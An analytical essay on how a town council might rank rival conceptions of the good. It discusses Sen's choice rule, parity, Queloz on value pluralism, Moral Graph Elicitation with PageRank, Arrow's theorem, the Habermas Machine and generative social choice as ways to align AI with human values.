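The economist Amartya Sen's standard for a justified choice works even when a ranking is incomplete. The chosen option must not be worse than any other, but it need not be at least as good as all of them. In Andersson and Herlitz's example, an agent chooses among an apple, a pear and an orange. The pear is better than the orange, but the apple is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to either of them. No fruit is at least as good as both the others, but the agent can still reject the orange, because it is worse than the pear, and choose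 either the apple or the pear.

The words "at least as well" matter. Hedden points out that many well-known writers say "not worse" instead, which makes the rule stronger and produces circles if some things are on a par. To see how, suppose that on each account *x+* is slightly better than *x*, and both are on a par with *y*. Three imaginary plans could then look like this:

| Plan | Achievement account | Fellowship account | Contemplation account |
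|---|---|---|---|
| P | *x+* | *y* | *x* |
| Q | *x* | *x+* | *y* |
| R | *y* | *x* | *x+* |

P is better than Q on the achievement account and not worse on the other two. In the same way, Q is better than R on the fellowship account, and R is better than P on the contemplation account. If the rule uses "not worse", then P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. No plan beats another if the rule uses "at least as well" instead, because things on a par are not at least as good as each other.

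The town's own scores are plain numbers, so this problem does not arise there. But the rule does not eliminate any of its four plans. The institutes plan has the highest achievement score, so nothing can match it on every account. The same is true of the festivals plan on the fellowship account and the retreats plan on the contemplation account. The mixed plan comes first on none, but it scores 6 throughout, and each of its rivals scores below 6 on two accounts. (Counting how many accounts favour each plan would not help either, because the three specialised plans defeat one another in a circle.)

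Broome's reading gives the same result. He holds that it is reasonable to choose any option that comes first on at least one acceptable way of making "better" precise. If these ways differ in how they weight the accounts, and the range of acceptable weights is wide, every plan qualifies. The mixed plan comes first under equal weights, and each specialised plan comes first when nearly all the weight is on its account.

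The rule can still eliminate some plans. Suppose a proposed grand parade would score 4 for achievement, 9 for fellowship and 0 for contemplation. The festivals plan, with 5, 10 and 0, does better on two accounts and equally well on the third, so the council can drop the parade without deciding which account is right. A council that uses AI to collect many more conceptions of the good should expect to eliminate fewer plans, because a plan has to do at least as well as its rival on each new account. But repeating the fellowship account under another name would not change which plans the rule eliminates, whereas it would distort a total score.

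Sen's standard implies that choosing among the remaining plans is rational. Chang disagrees if the plans are incomparable, because she thinks only a positive relation between the options can justify a choice. If the plans are on a par, she thinks a person can create a new reason for choosing one by committing to it. Some philosophers worry that a series of such choices could leave an agent worse off, which bears on whether an AI system should have gaps in its ranking.

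### What a ranking of conceptions would rank them by

The discussion so far has used rival accounts of the good to rank plans. Ranking the accounts themselves requires a further standard. Chang argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect. Two careers may be comparable in financial security, for example, even if they are incomparable in well-being. The question "Which conception of the good is best?" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the respect in which to compare them.

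There are at least five candidates, and each requires its user to accept something in advance.

| Standard | What puts one account above another | What its user must already accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | It is closer to the facts about what makes a life go well | There are such facts, and some way to find them |
| Coherence | It gives less contradictory advice | A view should guide choices consistently |
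| Endorsement | More people accept it, perhaps after reflection | A view about whose acceptance counts, and when |
| Fitness to live beside others | Its followers leave others free to follow different accounts | People owe one another fair terms |
| Results | The people who live by it fare better | A measure of how well people fare |

These standards can produce different rankings. A hermit's version of the contemplation account might be coherent and easy for neighbours to live with but have almost no supporters, while a popular account could be false.

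The last row shows most clearly why a neutral ranking is hard to find. Suppose the council tracks residents for ten years to learn which account has the best results. The achievement account will probably win if the council measures qualifications earned, and the fellowship account will probably win if it measures time spent with friends. Reported happiness isn't neutral either, although it looks fairer, because it is the measure a hedonist would choose.

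The general argument that no ranking is neutral has four steps:

1. Any ranking of conceptions ranks them in some respect.
2. The ranking can guide a choice only if that respect is worth caring about.
3. To say what is worth caring about in a way of life is to adopt a conception of the good.
4. Therefore every ranking of conceptions already assumes one of the things it claims to judge.

Chang doesn't make this argument, but her account of comparison supports its first half. She points out that accomplishment may look more important than pleasure in the abstract, but not to someone whose idea of a good life is a life of luxury. She also considers an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. The doctor has not misjudged the value of human life. Chang thinks that what matters in a particular situation determines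 the order of the values. Other philosophers believe that values have an order that doesn't depend on any further standard. Even if they are right, a council would still need a way to discover that order, and its residents would disagree about which way to use.

The third step is the weak one, because someone can care about one feature of conceptions of the good without holding any of them. For example, a person can prefer advice that does not contradict itself, or believe that people should leave their neighbours free to live differently, without taking a side between achievement and fellowship. The second belief is moral, and it counts against any account whose followers want to rule everyone else. But it is far less than a theory of the good life, which is why Rawls could build on a similar idea without asking citizens to agree about the good.

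The argument therefore shows that every standard depends on some assumptions, but not that all standards depend on equally many. Ranking accounts by their results requires a great deal to be assumed, because a measure of how well people fare is already most of a conception of the good. Ranking them by coherence requires little. The principle that the true account should come first favours none of them, but anyone who applies it has to rely on judgements about what is good, and the rival accounts dispute those judgements.

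Standards that make fewer assumptions tend to leave more accounts unranked. All three of the town's accounts could be coherent, and their followers could live side by side, so those two tests would not rank them. A council that wants a full ranking will have to use a standard that some residents can reasonably reject, and it should say openly which one.

### Whether truths about value form a system

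The philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that value pluralism gives reason to doubt that a sufficiently capable AI system could work out the truth about value from what people have already written. A council may therefore be unable to avoid these difficulties that way. Queloz starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that there is a "relatively simple web of truth out there in the world". If Amodei is right, a language model trained on patchy and partly false text could use the connections between truths to fill gaps and catch errors.

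Queloz calls truths systematic if they are consistent (they do not contradict each other) and cohesive (some can be inferred from others). He illustrates cohesion with a noughts-and-crosses grid that has a single cross, in the middle of the left column. Suppose a list of facts about the grid omits that the cross is not in the right-hand column. We can still infer this if we know that the cross is not in the top row, the bottom row or the middle-right square.

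His argument then has four main premises:

1. Where truths are systematic, a model can use their connections to go beyond its training data and correct it.
2. Where they are not, it can do so less.
3. If pluralism is correct, truths about value are at least partly unsystematic.
4. The more values conflict, the more a decision depends on what the person making it judges most important, and nobody else can make that judgement for them.

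He concludes from the first three that values will be harder for models to represent comprehensively than, for example, geography, and from the fourth that human agency keeps a larger role in practical decisions.

The argument depends most on its third premise. Queloz says that honesty may require an action that kindness forbids, and that both claims can be true. A conflict between two beliefs about geography is a sign that one of them is mistaken, but in ethics, he says, both can survive, and we feel regret about the one we don't act on. But regret is weak evidence, since monists can explain it too. The two claims also don't contradict each other, since "honesty counts in favour of telling her" and "kindness counts against it" can both be true, just as a flight can be both cheap and long. There may be no further truth about which consideration matters more, but that would make the system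 incomplete rather than inconsistent.

Truths about value also seem to have some cohesion. The small-improvement argument works only because people can infer one comparison from others. If plan A beats plan B on every account, and B beats plan C on every account, a model can infer that A beats C even if no text mentions that pair. A partial ranking is a consistent system with gaps. Queloz claims only that truths about value are partly unsystematic, and the gaps do support a weaker version of his third premise, but they don't show that models get little help from consistency in this area.

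Queloz's second argument for the premise is that moral thinking comes from many different traditions, and it would be surprising if such a messy history had produced a tidy system. This is a good reason to expect people's beliefs about value to be untidy. Whether the truths about value are untidy too depends on how closely they follow those beliefs, and pluralists disagree about that.

The second premise is plausible, but its practical effect may be modest, because Zhu and Lazar's models listed most of the points on the philosophers' checklists. This fits Queloz's view that language models are better than people at generating possible considerations. He worries instead about what the training data leaves out, and argues that even Kaleido, which represents conflicts between values explicitly, depends entirely on its dataset for completeness. Comparing the models' answers with philosophers'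 checklists can't reveal considerations that both missed.

In his most useful warning, he criticises a project that extracted norms from a language model and then filtered them for consistency. If the values really conflict, such a filter removes part of what the researchers wanted to record. The town would make the same mistake if it asked a model to reconcile its three accounts and then treated the result as better than all of them.

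One of the two ideas in the fourth premise is that even a person who receives perfect advice still has to decide to act on it. Queloz accepts that this would be true even if all values fitted together. The idea is also compatible with heavy reliance on AI. He argues that someone who resolved always to do what the model recommends would still have to decide when and how to act. This shows that she must keep some role, but that role could be as small as choosing when to act.

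Someone choosing between philosophy and consulting may find that the relevant considerations do not settle the matter, and that she has to discover which of them matter more to her. An answer that ignored this might be well informed but not true to who she is. This fits Chang's view of parity, which Queloz draws on, and is a good reason to treat an AI system's verdict about a career as advice.

Queloz's argument applies less directly to the town. A council has no single self to be true to, and residents who care most about achievement will not discover that they care most about fellowship by examining themselves more closely. To extend the argument to a public budget, Queloz would need another premise, such as that people have a right to decide together about their shared life. With that premise, a model could still collect the considerations and eliminate plans like the parade, but the residents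 would have to choose among the remaining four.

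## The moral graph, which ranks values by which is wiser

Residents who have to choose for themselves may want to know whether some of their values improve on others. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a process for finding out, called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people and records what they attend to when making a certain kind of choice. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one recorded value to another has become wiser. Their judgements form a network, the moral graph, and an algorithm picks out the values that rank highest in it. Moral Graph Elicitation is the clearest example so far of a working process that both produces and ranks values.

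### From an interview to a values card

In the trial, each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and a third user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

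Participants usually answer with a rule, a goal or a slogan. To find the value behind it, the interviewer may ask what good thing the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to in the same situation.

Klingefjord and colleagues take their idea of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who holds that people use values as a language for evaluating options, in terms such as noble or mundane. They define a value as a set of criteria that a person attends to in a certain kind of choice and regards as part of living well. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend might look for one that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because being open is just a means to having dinner. Klingefjord added in an online discussion that preferring brownies to cookies is not a value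 in the way honesty is, since it implies nothing substantial about how to live.

The result goes on a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. One word can lead to several cards. For example, honesty may mean attending to doubts about the evidence for a claim for one person and to whether the words feel true in the body for another. If a matching card already exists, the system offers the participant that one instead, and 95% of participants later said the shared card represented them well.

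Cards give more guidance than single words, and merging similar ones keeps duplicates out of the set. But each card covers only one kind of choice, and the cards in the trial describe how a chatbot should behave, not what makes a life go well. The council would have to ask residents about choices in their own lives and then connect the cards into conceptions of the good.

It is also hard to tell whether people recognise themselves in their cards. The paper prints one full interview, with a Christian participant who begins by calling abortion murder. After asking about her life, the interviewer produces a card called "Religious Adherence", on which ChatGPT helps users follow their religious beliefs. She accepts it only for Christian users, because encouraging any other faith would violate her own. The interviewer assures her that the card would not guide conversations with everyone. She refuses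 again, then agrees "only with fellow Christians", a condition that the printed card does not mention.

This was a hard case, because a language model had rated her first reply the most ideological of all the replies about abortion. But the assurance was misleading, because the project aimed to shape one model for everybody. The Meaning Alignment Institute, the organisation behind the process, had warned of this kind of problem in 2023. Its *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* says the interviewer could "lead the witness" towards cards that do not represent a person's true position. In the trial 97% of participants reached a card, but those cards were not necessarily accurate.

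### What makes one value wiser than another

On the paper's definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if learning to choose by the first means they no longer need the second. The new value may clarify what was really important about the old one, which Taylor calls an epistemic gain. Or it may balance the old value with others, an idea from Ruth Chang, the philosopher who argues for parity. For example, a value that shows when honesty should come before tact could replace both.

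Participants only have to judge one step at a time, so the definition does not rely on an ultimate standard such as maximising pleasure. Participants in the trial agreed that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity becomes wiser, since both values aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity serves that aim better. The definition also allows some pairs of values to go unranked. Participants did not rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment, and Klingefjord and colleagues describe a move between those two as a shift in focus rather than a gain in wisdom.

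However, the standard puts uncompromising views at a disadvantage, because a value often wins by incorporating what matters to supporters of rival values. For example, "Religious Adherence" ended up in a part of the graph where the winning card was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT considers each user's conscience and personal relationship with their faith. Someone who believes in obeying scripture could reasonably see that result as a loss.

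### How stories become arrows

Few people could apply this definition to a pair of cards without help, so GPT-4 writes stories for them to judge. It first groups cards that might be more or less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it writes down what both values were really about, what the second clarifies, and how each item on the first card changes. It turns these notes into a story. In one, the narrator believes in discipline and sticks to routines but feels exhausted and uninspired. After a chat with a friend about astronomy, the narrator eagerly spends hours on research and concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable route to achievement.

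Participants see the story beside the two cards and answer yes, no or not sure to whether the narrator became wiser. If a majority says yes, an arrow runs from the discipline card to the curiosity card. Each participant judges three stories, which the system selects for relevance to that person's own value.

Each arrow applies only in a stated context, in this case "when motivation is an issue". *Accounting for Context* (2026) gives a formal reason to keep contexts separate. It shows that a broad class of methods for combining moral judgements violates the weak Pareto principle, under which a group should rank one option above another if everyone in it does. It compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within every group reverses in the pooled data.

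The stories are the weakest part of the process, because each one is written to support the arrow it is supposed to test. It would be just as easy to write the opposite story, about someone who drifts from one interest to the next, finishes nothing, and learns that curiosity leads nowhere without discipline. If a majority approved that story too, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's writing more than the participants' values. A good test would show half the participants the reversed story, but Klingefjord and colleagues do not report one. They acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the stories and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations, which would be more authentic but would still present only one side.

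Each arrow also rests on few judgements. If 500 people judge three stories each, they produce 1,500 judgements. Even if all of these had gone to the 100 arrows in the final graph, each arrow would have received an average of 15.

### Ranking the cards with PageRank

Suppose the town's residents produce three cards about what kind of work the town should support. People who hold card B look for qualifications and discoveries. People who hold card A look for difficult work done well, wherever it is done, as the home-care worker wanted. People who hold card D look for that too, but also consider whether the work reaches those who need it. A majority thinks that someone who moves from B to A becomes wiser, and a majority thinks the same about moving from A to D, so the graph has an arrow for each move. The arrow from B to A answers the council's question about the care worker. By this standard,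 her view is a better version of the achievement account, because people who adopt it no longer need the old one.

A and D have one direct vote each, counting each arrow as a vote, so a simple count would leave them tied. Klingefjord and colleagues instead use PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. Imagine a reader who moves from card to card. At each step the reader follows an arrow with probability 0.85, a setting known as the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to one of the three cards at random. D has no outgoing arrow, so from there the reader always jumps at random. A card's score is the share of time that the reader spends on it in the long run:

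B = 0.05 + 0.85 × D/3

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × (D/3 + B)

D = 0.05 + 0.85 × (D/3 + A)

The 0.05 is each card's one-third share of the 0.15 probability of a random jump, and D/3 is each card's share of the jumps from D. The solution is about 0.18 for B, 0.34 for A and 0.47 for D. D scores higher than A because its one incoming arrow comes from a card that also has an incoming arrow.

The Meaning Alignment Institute defends this kind of indirect support with an example. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser than hers. Alice has in effect said that Betty is wise about this subject, so it may be reasonable to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too. But Alice approved only of Betty's value, and she could still disagree with Betty's judgements about other people's values. A resident could agree with the care worker about what counts as skilled work and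 disagree with her about who should benefit from it. The institute's design includes a setting for how far to follow such chains. The later paper says that the assumption that support carries along a chain seems to hold for at least one step and needs more research.

PageRank also ranks cards that nobody has compared. Suppose residents add two cards about fellowship, E and F, with an arrow from E to F. The scores are now about 0.31 for D, 0.22 for both A and F, and 0.12 for both B and E. No resident has compared achievement with fellowship, but D outranks F because it is at the end of a longer chain, and a chain's length depends partly on how many intermediate cards people happened to write. The arrows give only a partial ranking. The council could use PageRank to find the leading card within each chain, but should not read the scores as a ranking of achievement against fellowship.

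### What the trial found

OpenAI funded the trial through a scheme that gave 10 teams $100,000 each (*Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024). The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and took a median of 15 minutes. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. The graph contained only one small cycle, a set of arrows that leads back to its starting point, and the researchers ignored its arrows when ranking the values. They also left out about 4% of conflicts, in which participants found no value that both sides considered wiser.

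The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report on the trial, describes a stricter rule than a simple majority. The rule dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way. Only 2 of 71 possible arrows failed for this reason. Republicans and Democrats often agreed about which values ChatGPT should use, though they still disagreed about abortion.

This result is real but less surprising than it sounds. The interview replaces slogans and political goals with personal concerns before anyone votes, and the stories then present each change as an improvement. People may also find it easier to agree about how a chatbot should treat a frightened girl than about what she should do.

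About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, 75% gained respect for the other participants, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. The researchers also showed participants their own value with two neighbours from the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said their value had ended up in a fair position. Participants saw only this small part of the graph, so the result doesn't measure their view of the whole ranking.

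An appendix instead describes the 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That would be a much stronger result, because people can think they lost fairly without thinking they were wrong.

Even unanimous approval would not show that the ranking is correct. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should follow people's aspirations instead of their flaws, distinguishes a process's legitimacy from the quality of its norms, and notes that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms. Klingefjord and colleagues can partly answer this with the step-by-step definition of "wiser", which explains why people's judgements matter but not why a majority's verdict on a short story should be reliable. The participants had also never used a model trained on the graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall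 once the graph has consequences that some of them dislike.

For comparison, the researchers ran two studies with 300 people each on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's written statements. One repeated the public consultation from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that used such votes to write principles for a model, and the other used the abortion question. Participants in the moral graph trial answered every relevant survey question more favourably than the Pol.is participants. But they had also had a personal conversation about what mattered to them, which people may enjoy regardless of how their answers are used. To test whether the graph itself adds anything, researchers would have to interview everyone and then have half of them only vote on the cards.

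Another test examined whether the cards apply beyond the question that prompted them. Participants saw a mixture of cards and chose those that would be wise to use for their own question. They chose 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of those written for the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalise well. The figures could also mean that many cards are too general to distinguish advice about homework from advice about abortion, which would count against the claim that they are fine-grained. The test cannot separate these explanations because the system had already selected cards on themes close to each participant's own value.

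### Whether expertise rises to the top

A vote tends to favour the average opinion, and Klingefjord and colleagues hope the moral graph can find better opinions without anybody choosing the experts in advance. They tested this on the abortion question by treating people who had had or considered an abortion as experts. These people mentioned the value "Informed Autonomy" most often. As the researchers added arrows from more participants, that value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking, while its position in a simple vote count fell slightly.

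This result fits the prediction, but it concerns one value on one question. The search found 60 relevant conversations, which produced 20 different values. "Informed Autonomy" came up in 22% of the conversations, about 13, so most of the experts said something else. The participant who wanted ChatGPT to follow the Bible once thought she was pregnant and says she would have had an abortion. She may well be one of the 60, yet her value lost. A stronger test would check whether the experts' values as a group rose above everyone else's, and repeat this on questions where outsiders can independently identify good advice.

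### Conflicts of power and other populations

Klingefjord and colleagues accept that when a dispute is about who wins, there may be no balancing value that both sides consider wiser, and they say their process cannot resolve it. They expect such disputes to appear as cycles in the graph, because each group will call its own value the wiser one. They suggest that people could then use separate models or settle the matter another way, such as by voting.

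Cycles are an unreliable warning, however. If one group is much larger than the other, it can win every majority vote, and every arrow will then point toward the values it prefers. In the town, hundreds of residents might want the institutes while one disabled resident would lose three of the five hours of care they need. A graph built from those residents' votes could show no sign of this conflict. The stricter rule in the early report would help only if the people who object are a substantial minority.

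Klingefjord and colleagues also say that cost limited the trial to Americans, and that they don't yet know how well the process works in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The Meaning Alignment Institute had already worried that the interviews might suit Europeans and Americans better than Nigerians, and favour people who are good at introspection. If so, some groups would end up with clearer cards, and other participants might mistake that clarity for wisdom.

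### Thick models of value

The three developers of the moral graph later joined a larger group that placed it in a wider research programme. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still cause harm, because the operator's goals may conflict with other people's. They therefore propose jointly aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. In their main example, a social media user wants meaningful connection. The recommender system reduces this to engagement, the company to daily active users and the market to quarterly revenue, and each step loses more of what the user cared about.

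They blame two common ways of representing values. A preference ordering can record that someone put a career before relationships, but not whether the reason was ambition or social pressure. It also treats an addiction like any other choice. Plain text can express reasons, but it is too ambiguous. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

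Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which specify the form that a value must take but not its content, much as grammar constrains sentences without deciding what people say. They describe four ways to do this:

- restrict what counts as a value, as values cards do
- require a link to real practices, such as a norm that a community actually accepts
- test for a basic kind of fitness, such as whether people could justify a norm to one another
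- accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, as the moral graph's arrows do.

This gives the moral graph a clearer rationale and extends the idea from personal values to shared norms, but it adds no evidence that the process works. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and leave open whether Moral Graph Elicitation can work with larger and more diverse populations. As they say, thick models do not impose any single vision of flourishing, but the form still excludes some views. If someone thinks that living well consists in obeying God's commands, the interviewer treats those commands as rules and keeps asking what lies behind them.

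Li (2026), writing from outside the group, summarises the case for thick values in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. But Li warns that participatory methods rely on communities to articulate their own values, so places with weaker democratic institutions may get worse results.

### Whether anyone has trained a model on a moral graph

Nobody appears to have trained a model on a moral graph yet. Klingefjord and colleagues describe a system that would identify the context of a conversation, look up the highest-ranking card for it, and reward replies that attend to the things on the card. They said in 2024 that they were fine-tuning a model on a new and larger graph. In their paper's demonstration, which involves no training, one of the researchers plays a parent whose child refuses his prescribed medication, and GPT-4 follows a prompt to retrieve suitable cards from the trial before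 it replies.

The closest thing to a model trained on a moral graph is the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small open model from 2024. It marks the parts of its answers that draw on particular values, so users can see which considerations supposedly shaped them. But its training data came from another language model, which identified what deserved attention in each situation. The documentation for WiseLLama-8B does not mention a moral graph or any values from interviews. *Wise AI*, Klingefjord's grant proposal, included synthetic data from the start, and the project's brief final report gives no results.

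None of the Meaning Alignment Institute's post titles up to February 2026 announces a model trained on a moral graph. That month, Klingefjord argued in *Model Integrity and Character* that Anthropic's new constitution, an 84-page description of its Claude models' character, is a better approach than OpenAI's long list of rules. The constitution is written in ordinary prose, without the cards and arrows of a moral graph.

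## Ranking accounts by what people endorse

A moral graph is built by asking people which of two values is wiser. A council could instead ask residents which plan or account they endorse, and rank the options by their answers. But a vote can fail to produce an overall ranking, even when every voter can rank the options.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose each of the town's three accounts has one backer, who ranks the plans by their scores on that account, and nobody has proposed the mixed plan.

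| Backer of | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Institutes | Festivals | Retreats |
| Fellowship | Festivals | Retreats | Institutes |
| Contemplation | Retreats | Institutes | Festivals |

Two of the three backers prefer institutes to festivals, two prefer festivals to retreats, and two prefer retreats to institutes. Whichever plan the council chooses, a majority would prefer another. Voting theorists call this a majority cycle. Votes on the accounts can also cycle, since each backer may have a second-favourite account too.

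The mixed plan resolves the problem. It scores 6 on every account, so each backer ranks it just behind their favourite, and it beats each of the other plans by two votes to one. But it can win only if somebody thinks of it. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) make this point about the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered British voters the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. An intermediate option might have had much more support, but it wasn't on the ballot.

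### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group, and set five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- *Coherence*: the group's ranking covers every option and never goes in a circle, though it may contain ties.
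- *The Pareto condition*: if everybody ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- *Independence*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- *No dictator*: there is nobody whose preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else thinks.

Arrow proved that no rule for two or more voters meets all five conditions. A process that ranks accounts by endorsement must therefore violate at least one of them or use information that rankings don't contain.

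A points system avoids the incoherence that majority voting produced in the town's cycle, but it violates independence. Suppose each backer gives a plan one point for every plan ranked below it and half a point for every plan tied with it. The three specialised plans then tie on 3 points each. Now add the grand parade that the council rejected earlier, which scored 4, 9 and 0 on the three accounts. Nobody prefers it to the festivals, though the contemplation backer scores both at zero. The festivals plan now wins with 5.5 points, against 5 for the institutes and 4 for the retreats, because it gains the most points from comparisons with the parade. Anyone who wanted festivals could therefore have won the vote by proposing a similar but worse plan.

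The theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. A rule that adds up ratings of how strongly people feel can avoid the theorem's result, but it must assume that one person's 10 means the same as another's. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, call this assumption questionable and add that people could gain influence by exaggerating.

### The Habermas Machine

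A language model could help a council both to think of options like the mixed plan and to predict who would accept them. The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, does this for written statements of opinion. Its name refers to the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement would emerge among rational people deliberating under ideal conditions. It works as follows:

1. Members of a small group, usually five people, privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
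2. A language model drafts a set of candidate group statements, 32 for example, that try to express common ground.
3. A second model uses each person's written opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the leading statements go to the group.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule selects a winner. Each participant then writes a private critique of it.
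6. The system uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements. The participants rank those too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares every pair of statements by majority. If the majorities form a cycle, it looks at chains of victories, such as A beating B and B beating C, and treats each chain as being as strong as its weakest victory. A ranks above C if the strongest chain from A to C is stronger than the strongest chain from C to A. This violates independence, because a third statement can be a link in the chain between two others. But adding near-copies of a statement does not change the result, which is useful when a model may draft the same idea several times. Adding the parade would therefore leave the three specialised plans tied.

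*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system in experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare it with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators received training and were offered a generous bonus for winning, but they were not professionals, so it's unclear how the system would compare with an experienced mediator.

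Critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred the revision just because they had put more work into it. To check, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank some statements that used the critiques and some that ignored them. They still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

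The process also reduced division. Tessler and colleagues scored a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of an issue, so an 80 to 20 split scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points in the three sets of groups. In one set, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their groups did not converge. But groups converged about as much in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The benefit may therefore come from having any mediator, in which case the system's main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds.

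The statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and according to an analysis of the text, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. People's positions still shifted towards the majority overall. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

Tessler and colleagues reproduced their main findings with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, who met online for three weekly sessions. Agreement that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Nobody outside the original team appears to have replicated the experiments yet.

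### What critics say about the Habermas Machine

Some critics object to its aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. On Volpe's reading, Habermas treated a certain consensus as a precondition for deliberation and did not want discussion steered towards agreement. Tessler and colleagues answer the general worry by saying that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. This defence is reasonable, but it changes what the endorsement means, because a resident who approves of a fair summary of three accounts has not endorsed any of them.

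Other critics object to how little the participants do. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) credits the system with encouraging people to consider other perspectives but notes that they cannot talk to each other directly. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it gives humans a secondary role. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may lack the trust that people build in person, although it also protects them from pressure to say what others want to hear. That privacy could matter a great deal for accounts of flourishing, which people may hold for religious or very personal reasons.

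In the prediction step, the model may predict some people's votes less accurately than others', for example those of people who write in non-standard English. Participants in the experiments ranked the final candidates themselves, which limits the effect of these errors, but they could not vote for a statement that the model had already discarded.

Later proposals rely on models more heavily. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives hold the discussion, because reading and writing take up participants' time however fast the mediator works. But *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that the simulated groups agreed more than the real ones had. The task had a correct answer, so the result may not carry over to values. It is still a reason for a council to ask residents whether they endorse any agreement their AI representatives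 reach.

Scale is another problem, since the experiments used groups of no more than five people. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in a large group could produce short, bland statements. In the town, almost everyone might endorse "People should be able to achieve things, enjoy company and find some peace", but that wouldn't help the council choose a plan.

They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two more stages. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. But a view held by one person at each table, and so by 100 residents in all, could disappear at the first stage.

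### A slate of statements instead of one winner

Fish and colleagues avoid bland compromises by asking for several statements that together represent the population. They query a language model in two ways. In a *discriminative query*, they ask how highly a given person would rate a given statement. In a *generative query*, they ask for a new statement that a certain number of people in a group would all rate as highly as possible.

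Suppose a slate of five statements must represent 100 people, so each statement should represent 20. The process uses the model to find the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, matches it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and sets those people aside. It repeats these steps with the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

If the model answers every query perfectly, the process guarantees what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. This means that if any 20 people would all rate the same possible statement at a certain level or higher, such as "excellent", at least one of them will be matched to a statement they rate at least that highly.

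To prove this, suppose all 20 were matched to statements they rated below "excellent", and consider the moment when the process matched the first of them. All 20 were still waiting, so there was a statement available that 20 people would rate "excellent". The process chooses the statement with the best 20th-highest rating, so at least 20 of the people waiting must have rated the chosen statement "excellent". It matches that statement to the 20 who like it most, so the first person must have rated it "excellent", which contradicts the supposition.

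The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not just the options on a ballot, as in an ordinary vote. But it ensures a good match for only one member of each group, and only if the group makes up at least a fifth of the population. If a tenth of the town's residents held the contemplation account, the council would need a slate of ten statements to guarantee even one of them a match.

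The process avoids Arrow's theorem by not producing a group ranking. It also uses ratings, and assumes that "excellent" means the same thing from everyone. This is a weaker assumption than adding up scores would require, because the process does not depend on how much better "excellent" is than "well".

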